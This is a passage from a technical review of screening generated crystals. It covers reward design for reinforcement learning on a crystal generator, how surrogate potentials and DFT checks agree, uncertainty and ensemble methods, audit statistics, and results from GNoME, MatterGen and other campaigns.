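*Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record of what goes wrong. Its generator, OMatG, moves the atoms and cell from random starting values much as a flow model does, but handles the elements separately. Each atom's element starts masked, and at some point the generator picks it in one draw from a list of probabilities. Most earlier work on diffusion and flow models froze the elements during reinforcement learning or changed them only indirectly.

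Each round produces four groups of 16 crystals. A group shares the same starting noise, and its members diverge because generation is random. The program compares each crystal's reward with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

For the elements, the update then increases *A* times the ratio

$$q = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(\text{chosen element})}{p_{\text{old}}(\text{chosen element})}$$

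for each atom, so the elements of above-average crystals become more likely. An update gains nothing by pushing *q* outside the range 0.8 to 1.2, which keeps each step small. Over 750 rounds the program scores 48,000 crystals.

For each crystal, UMA runs up to 100 relaxation steps and supplies the hull distance, measured against a hull of UMA energies for LeMat-Bulk. In its final form the reward is

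$$r = -1 + c\,(r_{\text{stab}} + r_{\text{new}} + 1) + 0.4\,r_{\text{div}}$$

The stability term is the negative of the hull distance, limited to between −1 and 0. The novelty term is 1 for a crystal that is unique and absent from the training set, with partial credit if it is only one of these. The factor *c* is 1 until a composition occurs more than three times in a group, and drops to 0 at six. The diversity term, between 0 and 1, is higher for a crystal that brings the batch's mix of compositions closer to that of known materials. A new crystal on the hull scores 1 plus the diversity term, and one 0.3 eV/atom above the hull scores 0.7 plus the diversity term.

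### Five rewards and what each one produced

Prakash and colleagues developed this reward by fixing earlier ones that had failed. They call those failures reward hacking, the usual term for training that raises a score without achieving the goal the score is meant to measure.

| What the reward measured | What training produced | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small atomic movement during relaxation | Crystals that barely moved but had implausible energies | Reward energy |
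| Low formation energy | Strongly bound fluorides far above the hull | Reward hull distance |
| Low hull distance, without limit | Lithium–oxygen crystals far below the hull | No extra reward below the hull |
| Hull distance limited at zero, plus a geometry term | Oxygen–fluorine compounds with few known competitors | No credit where reference phases are few |
| The full reward, without a rule on single elements | Known elements in new packings | Penalty for single elements |

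The formation-energy run is the clearest case of a reward that the surrogate could compute well but that did not measure stability. After 350 rounds, the median formation energy was −2.31 eV/atom, but the median hull distance was +1.08 eV/atom. The share of crystals containing fluorine rose from 14% to 91%. CliqueFlowmer's search for low formation energies produced few stable crystals for the same reason.

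Switching the reward to hull distance exposed errors in the potential, UMA. The reward grew without limit as a crystal's predicted energy fell further below the hull, so the crystal UMA placed lowest in each group produced the largest update. Training moved the generator into a narrow family of lithium–oxygen compositions, which UMA's errors and a shortage of competing phases together put far below the hull.

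Capping the reward at zero removed the incentive to go below the hull, but crystals could still reach the hull easily wherever it was too high. Over 750 rounds the share of crystals containing fluorine rose from 11% to 59%, and the median crystal had only three reference phases. A KL penalty on the choice of elements didn't stop the drift, and the fluorine share in that run rose from 12% to 60%. Such a penalty limits how far the generator moves, but not in which direction. It may still be necessary, since Chen and colleagues found that training without one can leave the generator unable to produce sensible crystals.

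Prakash and colleagues then excluded crystals with sparse hulls from the reward calculation. If fewer than 12 known phases of the same elements lay within 1 meV/atom of the hull, they set the crystal's *A* to zero and left its reward out of the group average. Fluorides became less common, and oxides rich in copper and silver replaced them.

But training never lowers the probability of a crystal whose *A* is fixed at zero. Poor crystals therefore became less likely only in well-charted systems, and the share of output on sparse hulls rose from 19% to 58%. Almost all the growth was in single elements. Magnesium, for example, normally has a hexagonal packing. A cubic packing has nearly the same energy and may match no entry in the database, so it passes as metastable, unique and novel. When the team ran the first 20 such packings through MatterGen's evaluation code, 16 counted as S.U.N.

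Reinforcement learning caused this, since the original generator rarely made such cells. A second OMatG model, trained on the much larger Alexandria database, produced no single-element crystals that counted towards its mSUN rate before reinforcement learning and 104 per 1,000 crystals after it.

*Guiding Generative Models to Uncover Diverse and Novel Crystals via Reinforcement Learning* reports a related failure in a different generator, Chemeleon2. When Park and Walsh removed the diversity term from their reward, the model generated almost only one composition. Small changes in the cell and atomic positions were enough for each copy to count as unique and novel.

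### What the guards bought, and what they cost

The final reward abstains on sparse hulls but gives single elements the worst possible stability score. It gives the same score to any crystal more than 0.1 eV/atom below the hull, on the grounds that such a value signals a failure of the potential. Prakash and colleagues scored 2,500 crystals from each run with LeMat-GenBench. They also trained Chemeleon2 with their reward in place of its own. The last column multiplies out their published shares:

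| Run | mSUN rate | Single elements, share of mSUN crystals | Sparse hulls, share of mSUN crystals | mSUN crystals with 12 or more reference phases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OMatG before training | 13.4% | 2.1% | 21.7% | 263 |
| No single-element guard | 37.6% | 53.5% | 63.4% | 344 |
| Penalty for every sparse hull | 33.6% | 0.1% | 3.6% | 811 |
| All guards | 45.5% | 0.4% | 23.5% | 871 |
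| Chemeleon2, own reward | 36.6% | 1.0% | 7.9% | 843 |
| Chemeleon2, new reward | 43.7% | 0% | 2.1% | 1,070 |

Without the single-element guard, the benchmark score nearly tripled, but the number of crystals on well-referenced hulls rose by less than a third. With all the guards, both more than tripled. Penalising every sparse hull, instead of abstaining, lowers the headline rate by 12 points but loses only 60 of the crystals on well-referenced hulls. The argument for abstaining is that a sparse system may be unexplored, and so might contain a new material.

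Chemeleon2 with the new reward does better in the last column, although OMatG has the higher mSUN rate. Chemeleon2's decoder, which turns its internal representation into a crystal, stays frozen during training and seldom produces odd compositions. OMatG can generate any composition, including ones the reward was not designed to handle. Each of these swaps was run only once, so the gap could partly be due to chance.

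Some of the guards also work against good crystals. A genuinely new phase 0.15 eV/atom below the hull would be penalised, and one 0.05 eV/atom below earns no more than a crystal exactly on it. The limit at zero probably helps explain why training did not increase the number of new, unique crystals at or below the hull, which was 8 before training and 7 after. The mSUN rate does not show this. Moving a crystal from 0.1 eV/atom above the hull down to the hull adds only 0.1 to the reward, while being new and unique adds 1. Training cut the average hull distance from 0.192 to 0.070 eV/atom, which is enough to pass the loose limit.

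The share of valid crystals fell from 94.1% to 69.8%, leaving nearly a third of the output unusable. The 45.5% score already counts invalid crystals as failures, so the drop doesn't inflate it. Prakash and colleagues don't explain the drop, but their other runs suggest that the choice of elements is responsible. Validity stayed at 93.5% when they trained OMatG with its elements frozen, and Chemeleon2 reached 98.7% with the same reward. The reward penalises malformed cells but ignores charge balance, which is one of the validity checks of Betala and colleagues, so compositions whose charges can't balance are the most likely cause.

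Prakash and colleagues argue that the gain needs reinforcement learning on the elements. The run with frozen elements supports this, since its mSUN rate was only 9.8%, but it also used a simpler reward with no novelty or diversity terms. Their other control is weaker. They generated 47,795 crystals with the original OMatG and kept the 2,500 with the best stability scores. The mSUN rate was 7.7%, because most of the selected crystals were already known. At an mSUN rate of 13.4%, the full pool should have held about 6,000 mSUN crystals. A fairer comparison would have removed known crystals before ranking, as the reward in effect does. Even without that step, the ranking yielded 72 new crystals at or below the hull, about ten times as many as the trained generator, for the same number of surrogate evaluations.

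### What DFT confirmed

The reward and the benchmark both use UMA energies and LeMat-Bulk hulls, and both credit novelty. Without the novelty term, the mSUN rate was still 39.3%, so most of the gain doesn't come from rewarding novelty directly. The shared energies are a bigger concern, and checking them requires DFT.

Prakash and colleagues relaxed 90 crystals with DFT, starting from UMA's geometries. The crystals came from the original generator and several training runs, and were chosen mostly at random within categories fixed in advance. They excluded two crystals whose calculations failed, and 67 of the remaining 88 had at least 12 reference phases. UMA and DFT agreed on whether a crystal lay within 0.1 eV/atom of the hull in 63 of those 67 cases, with a mean difference in hull distance of 0.016 eV/atom.

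One of the 63 agreements is on Co₁₀Ho, which both methods placed outside the limit. UMA put it just outside, at 0.101 eV/atom, and DFT put it at 0.283 eV/atom. Of the 66 crystals that UMA placed within the limit, DFT confirmed 62 (94%). For the final generator alone, DFT confirmed 19 of 21, and with so few crystals the true rate could be between about 70% and 97%.

That is far better than CliqueFlowmer's result with M3GNet. UMA is a much better potential, and the guards keep training from exploiting its worst errors. Training probably still selects for some errors. In all four disagreements DFT gave the higher energy, and the mean difference was 0.026 eV/atom for the final generator, compared with 0.009 for the run without the single-element guard. The samples differ in chemistry, though, so training may not be the cause.

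The largest error was for Mg₂Yb₄, which UMA placed 0.012 eV/atom below the hull and DFT placed 0.155 eV/atom above it. It was the only one of the 67 crystals that UMA predicted to be strictly stable, meaning at or below the hull. None were strictly stable according to DFT, so UMA and DFT agree only on metastable crystals.

A crystal that DFT confirms as metastable can still be uninteresting. The final generator's output had a mean formation energy of −0.055 eV/atom, against −0.733 before training, which means that it had moved towards weakly bound alloys. Where compounds bind weakly, the hull lies close to zero and almost any mixture of similar metals falls within 0.1 eV/atom of it. Seven of the final generator's 22 well-referenced test crystals contain only rare-earth metals, apart from one that also contains actinium. Another is HgK₁₉, which is potassium with one atom in twenty replaced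 by mercury. DFT places it 0.037 eV/atom above the hull, within the metastable range, but this figure is low because the cell's total of 0.74 eV is divided among 20 atoms. The single-element guard doesn't apply to HgK₁₉ because it has two elements. Chemeleon2's own reward also pushed its output towards metals when Park and Walsh trained it on the larger dataset, where the share of non-metals fell from 27.2% to 16.3%.

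### Why DFT could not settle the other 21

On the 21 crystals with sparse hulls, UMA and DFT agreed 19 times, with a mean difference of 0.020 eV/atom. Prakash and colleagues rightly do not count these agreements as confirmations. The DFT calculations checked each candidate's energy, but the competing phases came from the same database, so any phase missing from UMA's hull was missing from the DFT hull too. DFT places K₁₂Pb 0.041 eV/atom above the known potassium–lead phases. Further calculations on K₁₂Pb alone cannot show whether an unrecorded potassium–lead compound would raise that distance to 0.2 eV/atom, much as added phases raised the hull distance of Mg₂IrH₆. Finding out requires proposing the likely competitors and running DFT on them, which takes far more computation than checking one candidate.

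The line between ample and sparse reference data is uncertain. Prakash and colleagues sorted the crystals by the number of phases near UMA's hull, but they also list the number near the DFT hull. By the DFT count, 35 of the 67 well-referenced crystals have fewer than 12 reference phases, and LuPr₂Sm₅, one of the four disagreements, has only four. The number of phases near a hull also doesn't measure how thoroughly researchers have searched a system. Two metals that form few compounds will look sparsely referenced even if chemists know them well, and a system with a dozen recorded phases may still be missing an important one.

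## Deciding which candidates to calculate

Even a well-guarded screen usually passes more crystals than a group can check, so DFT time works as a fixed budget. The usual choice is to start with the crystals that the surrogate rates most stable and work down the list until the budget runs out. A group can also spend it in other ways:

| Rule | What the DFT results show | What they can't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
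| Best predicted first | Many confirmed crystals, if the ranking is sound | How many stable crystals the screen threw away |
| Most uncertain first | The right verdict on close calls | Whether confident predictions are right |
| Only where several potentials agree | Whether a cleaner shortlist holds up | Stable crystals that one potential rejected |
| Random sample | The true success rate of the pool sampled | Much that is new, if stable crystals are rare |

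### Best predicted or most uncertain

The choice between the top two rules depends on why the group is running DFT. If it wants DFT to confirm as many stable crystals as possible, it should calculate the candidates most likely to be stable, because the expected number confirmed is the sum of the calculated candidates' probabilities of being stable.

Kang and colleagues analyse a campaign in which DFT guides a more expensive step, such as synthesis. A stable crystal is worth 1 and each attempt costs *c*, so a group with no further information attempts any crystal whose probability *p* of being stable exceeds *c*. A DFT calculation helps only if it changes that decision. It can save the cost of a failed attempt, or rescue a stable crystal that the group would have dropped. Its average value is

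$$\min\{\,p(1-c),\;(1-p)\,c\,\}$$

With *c* = 0.5, a calculation on a crystal with a 98% chance of being stable is worth only 0.01, because the group would have tried to make it anyway. At a 50% chance the calculation is worth 0.25, and at 5% it is worth 0.025. If a DFT calculation costs 0.05, it is worthwhile only for crystals with a 10% to 90% chance of being stable.

The same logic applies to steps that need less computation. Kang and colleagues made a quick first estimate for each WBM crystal, then asked which ones to relax with a learned potential if only a tenth could be relaxed. Starting with the crystals most likely to be stable gave at most 4% of the benefit of relaxing them all, while starting with those nearest the decision point gave 76–78%.

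Both rules rely on the surrogate's probabilities. If the surrogate gives a stable crystal a very low probability of being stable, the crystal is neither near the top of the list nor near the decision point, so neither rule selects it for DFT.

### Using disagreement to measure uncertainty

A learned potential normally gives an energy without an error bar. One way to estimate the uncertainty is to run an ensemble of different models and measure the spread of their predictions. *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models* (Kai Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) combined eleven existing universal potentials, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. For each arrangement of atoms, it measured how far each potential's forces differed from the ensemble average. On over a million test arrangements from OMat24, this spread had a rank correlation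 of 0.87 with the true force error (1 would mean identical rankings).

That is good evidence that disagreement can flag very bad predictions, but weaker evidence that it can flag wrong stability predictions, because the errors in this test spanned about five orders of magnitude. A measure that separates errors of 10 eV/Å from errors of 0.01 eV/Å may not separate hull-distance errors of 0.01 and 0.04 eV/atom. After Kai Liu and colleagues discarded the most uncertain fifth of the arrangements, the typical energy error was still close to 0.05 eV/atom.

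Shuang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *Model Accuracy and Data Heterogeneity Shape Uncertainty Quantification* that uncertainty also tracks error more closely when the potential is more accurate, so the estimates are least reliable for the least accurate potentials, where they are needed most.

### Why potentials make the same mistakes

Disagreement reveals only the errors that the models don't share. Suppose each model's error has standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The spread between models is then

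$$\text{spread} = \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

*On the Uncertainty Estimates of Equivariant-Neural-Network-Ensembles Interatomic Potentials* (2023) describes an ensemble of 30 networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Their errors on 1,000 unseen arrangements of atoms had a correlation of about 0.88, so the spread of their predictions was only 0.35 times a single network's typical error, which understates the error by a factor of nearly three. Averaging the 30 predictions reduced the error only to 0.94 times that of a single network. Training eight networks on different subsets of the data didn't reduce the correlation.

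Models trained on the same data learn from the same faulty DFT labels and the same surplus of structures near energy minima, and they lack examples of the same kinds of crystal. Using different architectures can't supply the missing information. In Hart and Pursley's alloy benchmark, the errors of two potentials had an average rank correlation of 0.61 when their training data came from the same generation and 0.40 when it came from different generations. This difference supports mixing training sets, but errors correlated at 0.40 are still far from independent.

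The three potentials that wrongly placed Mg₂IrH₆ on the hull also shared a training set. Gadallah and Ismail chose them because the training data for newer potentials already included the reference phases, and they count the three potentials as "one sample rather than three".

Agreement between models can also be reliable when they predict stability and misleading when they predict instability. Xiaoqing Liu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Local topology hallucinations in universal machine-learned interatomic potentials*, shifted atoms slightly from their resting positions and checked whether MACE, CHGNet and M3GNet predicted that the energy would rise, as it should in a stable arrangement, or fall. When the models split two to one, DFT confirmed the majority in 55 of 57 cases where it predicted a rise, but in only 5 of 56 where it predicted a fall. Unanimous predictions of a rise were right in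 all 15 cases, but unanimous predictions of a fall in only 5 of 14. M3GNet had different training data from the other two, so mixing training sets didn't prevent the shared error.

The tests used the directions in which the potentials predicted the least resistance. This favours false instabilities, so the failure rate would be lower for arbitrary directions. Checking a predicted instability takes only two DFT calculations, with the atoms moved 0.01 Å each way. In a later test, this check showed that 9 of 12 predicted instabilities were false.

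### The price of requiring agreement

Take the earlier pool of 10,000 candidates, 500 of them stable, and a potential that finds 80% of the stable crystals and wrongly passes 5% of the rest. With three such potentials whose mistakes are independent, the outcomes are:

| A crystal passes if | Stable crystals kept, of 500 | Unstable crystals passed, of 9,500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One chosen potential approves | 400 | 475 |
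| At least two of three approve | 448 | 69 |
| All three approve | 256 | 1 |

If the potentials make identical mistakes, all three rows become 400 and 475, and the extra potentials add nothing. Real ensembles fall between identical and independent errors. When errors are independent, a majority vote improves both columns, while a unanimous vote removes almost every unstable crystal but also discards nearly half the stable ones. A unanimous vote can suit a group that can run only 50 calculations, but it is a poor choice for a group that wants to know what a chemical system contains.

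### A claim that the errors are unrelated

In *Proof-Carrying Materials*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) are much more optimistic about combining potentials, and much more pessimistic about using only one. They report that CHGNet, used alone as a stability filter on 25,000 WBM crystals, missed 93% of the stable ones (a recall of 0.07). They also found pairwise correlations of 0.13, 0.10 and −0.01 between the largest forces that CHGNet, MACE and TensorNet predicted for 5,000 crystals.

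I don't think the recall of 0.07 that Basu and Chakraborty report for CHGNet is reliable. CHGNet's recall is 0.76 on Matbench Discovery, which also uses WBM crystals, and 0.84 on Hart and Pursley's alloys. Basu and Chakraborty also report a precision of 0.47 and a false positive rate of 10.7%, which are consistent with a recall of 0.07 only if about 57% of the sample was stable. CHGNet would then have passed 7% of the stable crystals and 10.7% of the unstable ones, which is worse than choosing at random.

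A stable share of 57% is implausibly high. About 15% of WBM crystals lie on or below the hull, and Kang and colleagues count 1.6 times as many in the 0.025 eV/atom above it as in the same range below. So at most about 40% can lie within 0.025 eV/atom of the hull, the limit that Basu and Chakraborty used. Basu and Chakraborty also list a CHGNet error of 10.49 eV/atom for brass, one of their worst cases. That is over 150 times CHGNet's mean error on Matbench Discovery, which suggests that the energies were on different scales or that the geometry was wrong.

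Elsewhere in the same paper, CHGNet has a recall of 0.676 on 10,000 WBM crystals. In that test, a crystal passes if CHGNet predicts no force above 50 eV/Å, which is a poor indicator of stability. Of the crystals that passed, 56.4% were stable, compared with 57.0% of the whole sample, so the filter did no better than chance. Its recall is therefore close to the share of all crystals that passed, 68.3%.

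The force correlations have a different problem, which is that they come from unrealistic structures. Basu and Chakraborty kept each crystal's composition and volume but calculated the atoms' positions from the golden ratio, which pushes some atoms extremely close together. For the brass cell, DFT gives a force of 557 eV/Å, compared with less than about 0.05 eV/Å in a relaxed crystal. Such arrangements are rare in the potentials' training data, so predictions for them are weak evidence of the errors the potentials share near an energy minimum. The correlations also compare predicted forces rather than errors, which would require DFT forces for all 5,000 cells to calculate, and a few enormous values can dominate this kind of correlation.

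CHGNet and MACE appear to fail on many of the same cells. CHGNet predicted a force above 50 eV/Å for 1,553 of the 5,000 cells. MACE did the same for all but 218 of those, or 86%, compared with 73% of cells overall. In a separate comparison in the paper, 97.8% of CHGNet's failures were also failures for TensorNet, and the errors had a correlation of 0.69.

One finding that does hold up is that DFT forces on 18 of the artificial cells were typically about 12 times as large as CHGNet's. This fits the softening that Deng and colleagues measured, and it matters for generated cells with crowded atoms. But the paper doesn't establish that potentials make unrelated mistakes on realistic crystals.

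### Intervals built from past errors

Conformal prediction sets error bars from the surrogate's past errors. A group calculates some crystals with DFT, sorts the surrogate's absolute errors on them, and uses one of those errors as the half-width of the interval. With 99 crystals and a 90% target, it uses the 90th smallest. If that error is 0.06 eV/atom, a crystal predicted at −0.02 eV/atom gets an interval from −0.08 to +0.04. For any distribution of errors, such intervals contain the DFT value at least 90% of the time on average, provided that the new crystals come from the same pool as the calibration crystals.

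A shortlist breaks that condition because its crystals were chosen for their low predictions. In the earlier example, where the pool had a mean hull distance of 0.15 eV/atom and both standard deviations were 0.10, a 90% interval has a half-width of 0.16. Among crystals predicted at −0.10, this interval contains the true value only about 71% of the time, and nearly all the misses are crystals whose true hull distance is above the interval, meaning they are less stable than predicted.

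The method can instead limit how many stable crystals a filter discards. Kang and colleagues took DFT results for 595 randomly chosen candidates, of which 32 were stable, and set the cutoff at the third-lowest probability the surrogate gave any of the 32. A new stable crystal from the same pool has about a 9% chance of falling below the cutoff. On a later random sample, the cutoffs for eight potentials kept 88–95% of the stable crystals and passed 13–27% of all candidates. When the team set the cutoffs from WBM crystals, the screens kept only 74–85% of the stable crystals, because the new candidates came from a different pool.

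With only 32 stable examples, the guarantee is also less reliable. It holds on average over many possible calibration sets, but any one set may miss the target. To be 90% sure that theirs met it, Kang and colleagues would have had to pass 21–64% of all candidates.

### A weak predictor that still ranks usefully

A ranking can save DFT time even when its predicted values are poor. *InvDesMobility* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) searched for two-dimensional semiconductors with high carrier mobility, a measure of how easily charge moves through a material. Each mobility takes a long series of DFT calculations, so, as in stability screening, only some candidates can be calculated.

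The neural network ALIGNN was trained on 280 materials with calculated mobilities and always tested on formulas it hadn't seen. Its average error was 0.679 in the base-ten logarithm of mobility, so a typical prediction was wrong by a factor of nearly five. The rank correlation with DFT was only 0.393. Yet the 28 materials that the network ranked highest included 8 of the 28 with the highest DFT mobilities, compared with an average of 2.8 for a random choice.

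Using the ranking to choose 28 materials to calculate would therefore have nearly tripled the yield, but it would have missed 20 of the 28 best materials. The ranking is useful for deciding which materials to calculate first, but a poor basis for discarding any. With so few materials, the true recovery rate could be from about 15% to 47%.

The ranking did little to narrow down the generated materials. In the one batch that Li and colleagues describe in detail, the screens before the ranking step cut 100,000 generated structures to 13. The largest cut near the end of that screening came from a check for vibrational instability, which left 15 of 354 structures. Ranking with ALIGNN then removed three of the 13, leaving 10 to calculate.

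### Learning from each batch

Active learning adds each batch of DFT results to the training data, retrains the surrogate, and uses the new version to choose the next batch. The crystals with the most uncertain predictions are often the most useful to calculate, because the model learns little from those it already predicts correctly. To train a small potential for tungsten, Kai Liu and colleagues ran DFT only on the atomic arrangements where an ensemble of models disagreed, and labeled the rest with the best existing potential. Their potential was about as accurate as one trained entirely on DFT, but needed only 4% as many DFT labels.

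Bad labels can spread through such a loop, so Li and colleagues added a mobility to the training data only if the calculations behind it passed checks on convergence and fit quality. They attempted to calculate 2,064 mobilities for the starting materials, and 573 passed.

A loop can also underestimate how many stable crystals remain to be calculated. Kang and colleagues simulated campaigns that chose 250 crystals a round from a pool of 30,000 for 20 rounds. Recalibrating the loop's probabilities on the chosen crystals made it underestimate the number of stable crystals left by 76–80%. A likely reason is that the chosen crystals had unusually optimistic predictions. Correcting for that optimism lowers the probabilities of all the others, including those whose predictions weren't too optimistic.

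### What a random sample is for

About 6% of the random candidates that Kang and colleagues tested were stable on the Materials Project hull, against 98% of ORB-v3's top 100. Random candidates are still worth calculating because the surrogate did not select them, so their results can correct it. Forecasts calibrated on WBM crystals overstated the number of stable new candidates by 16–39%. Adjusting these forecasts with 200 random DFT results cut the typical error to about one percentage point. With only 25 random results, the adjustment made the forecast worse in most draws.

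A group can also sample the crystals that its filter rejected, which is the most direct way to find out how many stable ones it missed. In the pool of 10,000, the single potential rejects 9,125 crystals, of which 100 are stable. A random sample of 100 rejects would contain about one stable crystal on average and would have a one-in-three chance of containing none. If it contained none, up to about 3% of the rejects, or some 270 crystals, could still be stable, so the group could say only that the filter's recall is probably above 60%. The group can get a better estimate by sampling more heavily just above the cutoff, where most of the missed crystals should be, and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

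### Auditing the approved list

Suppose a screen approves 2,000 crystals. A group picks 100 of them at random, relaxes them with DFT, and finds that 60 pass the same stability test. The best estimate of the confirmed fraction is 60%. With $\hat p$ = 0.60, *n* = 100 and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson formula gives its 95% interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}} = \frac{0.619 \pm 0.098}{1.038}$$

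The interval runs from 50% to 69%, so DFT would confirm between about 1,000 and 1,380 of the 2,000 crystals.

The expected number of relaxations per confirmed crystal is one divided by the confirmed fraction. At 60% this is 1.67, with a range of 1.4 to 2.0. If a relaxation takes 100 core-hours, each confirmed crystal takes about 167 core-hours, and probably between 145 and 199. Calculations that fail to converge also use core-hours, so they belong in this total, and reporting them separately keeps them from being counted as unstable. The audit takes little extra computing time, because the 60 confirmed crystals are among those the group was looking for.

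The size of the sample sets the precision:

| Audited crystals | Confirmed | 95% interval | Relaxations per confirmed crystal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 15 | 41–77% | 1.3–2.5 |
| 100 | 60 | 50–69% | 1.4–2.0 |
| 400 | 240 | 55–65% | 1.5–1.8 |

The interval is valid only if the group chose the crystals at random. The top 100 would probably do better than the rest of the list, so the group would learn little from them about the other 1,900. With a random sample, the interval holds for this list even if the failures are concentrated in one chemical family. If the generator has been retrained or the chemistry has changed, the group needs a new audit for the next batch.

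## How often density-functional calculations confirm the screened candidates

The result of an audit like this depends on choices in the DFT calculation that can move a crystal across the stability limit. Published checks also differ in which crystals they test and what counts as passing, and their success rates range from 0% to over 95%.

### How a DFT check works

A group first copies the settings of its reference database so that the candidate's energy can be compared with the energies on the hull. A DFT program builds the electrons' wavefunctions out of plane waves and ignores waves above an energy cutoff, which Szymanski and Bartel set at 520 eV. It also samples the wavefunctions on a grid of k-points and replaces each atom's inner electrons with a fixed approximation. Changing any of these settings shifts the total energy, sometimes by far more than the candidate's distance from the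 hull.

PBE spreads out the outer electrons of some transition metals too much, so the Materials Project adds a correcting term, the Hubbard U, for certain metals in oxides and fluorides. Szymanski and Bartel write that they follow this convention, but they list 3.9 eV for iron, 3.7 eV for cobalt and 5.3 eV for copper. The Materials Project uses 5.3 eV for iron, 3.32 eV for cobalt and no such term for copper. This may be only an error in the text, but if the calculations used the printed values, the energies of the new iron, cobalt and copper oxides aren't comparable with the hull.

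Every magnetic calculation also started with all the atomic moments pointing the same way. If a crystal's lowest-energy state has alternating moments, the calculation can miss that state and give too high an energy, which makes the crystal look less stable than it is.

Full relaxation can only lower the density-functional energy calculated at the surrogate's geometry, so a crystal already below the hull will stay there. A crystal slightly above the hull may drop below it, so a single energy at that geometry is a weak reason to reject it.

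Szymanski and Bartel turned off symmetry constraints for the full relaxation so that atoms could leave symmetric positions. A relaxation usually keeps the plane waves chosen for the starting cell, so its final energy is slightly off if the cell has changed size. Many groups therefore compute one more energy at the final geometry. Junchi Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Site-orbit masked twin-branch Transformer for symmetry-constrained crystal generation*, relaxed until the forces fell below 0.01 eV/Å and then computed that energy on a finer k-point grid.

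PBE makes systematic errors when it compares an oxide with oxygen gas, and the Materials Project's 2020 correction scheme compensates by lowering an oxide's energy by 0.687 eV per oxygen atom. For an ABO₃ compound, that is 3 × 0.687 / 5, or 0.41 eV/atom. A group that forgot the correction for its own candidate would place it 0.41 eV/atom too high, because the competing oxides on the hull already include it. Junchi Liu and colleagues instead recalculated the pure elements and the competing phases with their own settings. This takes more computing time, but it removes any mismatch between their energies and the database's.

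The group can then compute the hull distance. Junchi Liu and colleagues excluded all their candidates from the hull, whereas Szymanski and Bartel included theirs.

Some calculations never finish, because the electronic loop doesn't converge or the relaxation runs out of steps. A group can rerun these with different settings, but a few usually still fail. Leaving them out of the total assumes that they would have passed as often as the others, which is doubtful if they failed because the geometries were poor.

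Junchi Liu and colleagues shortlisted 140 crystals and had complete results for 93, of which 21 were stable. That is 23% of the completed crystals and 15% of the shortlist. If the other 47 were all stable, the share of the shortlist would be 49%. Liu and colleagues don't explain the missing results. They report stable crystals as a percentage of the full shortlist, but stable or metastable crystals as a percentage of the completed ones.

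### GNoME

The best-known large campaign is Google DeepMind's GNoME, described in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023). The team made candidates in two ways. One was to alter known crystals by substitution and predict the energy of each result with an ensemble of neural networks. The other was to give the networks only chemical formulas, then try 100 random arrangements of atoms for each promising formula.

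DFT calculations tested the networks' candidates, and the results, including those for unstable crystals, became training data for the next round. In the first round, DFT confirmed under 6% of the candidates chosen from structures and under 3% of those chosen from formulas alone. After six rounds, the rates were over 80% and 33%, and the networks' average error on relaxed crystals had fallen to 11 meV/atom.

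The 80% figure applies to networks already trained on DFT results for many similar crystals produced by the same substitution procedure. A group that applies a ready-made potential to the output of a new generator is in a situation closer to GNoME's first round than to its last.

The campaign found 2.2 million crystals below the previously known hull, but only about 381,000 new crystals lay on the hull after the team added the discoveries to it. Most of the crystals that DFT had confirmed were therefore unstable relative to other crystals from the same campaign. Aduru's later analysis, described earlier, found that a further share were unstable under a different DFT approximation.

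The novelty of the 2.2 million is also disputed. *Fine-tuning-Free Diffusion Model with Adaptive Constraint Guidance for Inorganic Crystal Structure Generation* (De Lambilly, Baturin and colleagues, 2026) cites a critique that many were recombinations of known compounds. Novelty is separate from the accuracy of the DFT energies, which can be right even for a trivial variant.

### MatterGen without a filter

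The 1,024 MatterGen crystals that Zeni and colleagues relaxed with DFT had not passed a stability filter, so they measure the generator rather than a surrogate. Their largest reference set holds 1,081,850 structures from the Materials Project, Alexandria and the ICSD, which Zeni and colleagues recomputed to make the energies consistent. They also report the result for the Materials Project alone:

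| Reference set | Below the hull | Within 0.1 eV/atom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Materials Project | 13% | 78% |
| All three sources | 3% | 75% |

Both rows use the same crystals and DFT energies. Adding competing phases removed more than three-quarters of the crystals from the strictly stable group, but it lowered the share within the looser limit by only three percentage points.

Szymanski and Bartel also found 3.0% of MatterGen's crystals stable, but the match is a coincidence because they used the smaller Materials Project hull, a version of MatterGen trained on less data, and only crystals absent from the Materials Project.

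Their own figures also suggest that the stricter definition of stable explains only about half of the gap to MatterGen's earlier S.U.N. rate of about 38%. At a limit of 0.1 eV/atom, 11–20% of the crystals from their generative models passed, compared with 58% from substitution. The smaller training set probably accounts for much of the remaining gap to MatterGen.

### The same generators with and without CHGNet

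Szymanski and Bartel ran the clearest test of what a surrogate filter adds. Besides the 500 unfiltered crystals from each source, they did density-functional calculations on 500 that CHGNet had predicted to be stable. Two of the six sources are CDVAE, an older diffusion model, and FTCP, which compresses crystals into an embedding and samples points close to known materials.

The last column of the table is an estimate of what the filter should have achieved. On Matbench Discovery, CHGNet finds 76% of stable crystals and wrongly passes about 13% of unstable ones. Putting those rates into the precision formula, along with each source's unfiltered share, gives the expected result:

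| Source | Stable under DFT, no filter | Stable under DFT, CHGNet-approved | Expected after filtering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FTCP | 2.0% | 22.4% | 11% |
| CrystaLLM | 2.4% | 17.0% | 13% |
| Element substitution | 9.2% | 15.2% | 37% |
| Random filling of known structure types | 1.4% | 7.6% | 8% |
| MatterGen | 3.0% | 3.8–8.8% | 15% |
| CDVAE | 1.8% | 3.8–8.8% | 10% |

(Szymanski and Bartel give a single range for MatterGen and CDVAE.)

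The CHGNet filter improved the results from every source, but at least three in four of the crystals it approved were unstable, mostly because few candidates were stable to begin with. Random filling, for instance, did almost exactly as well as expected from the benchmark.

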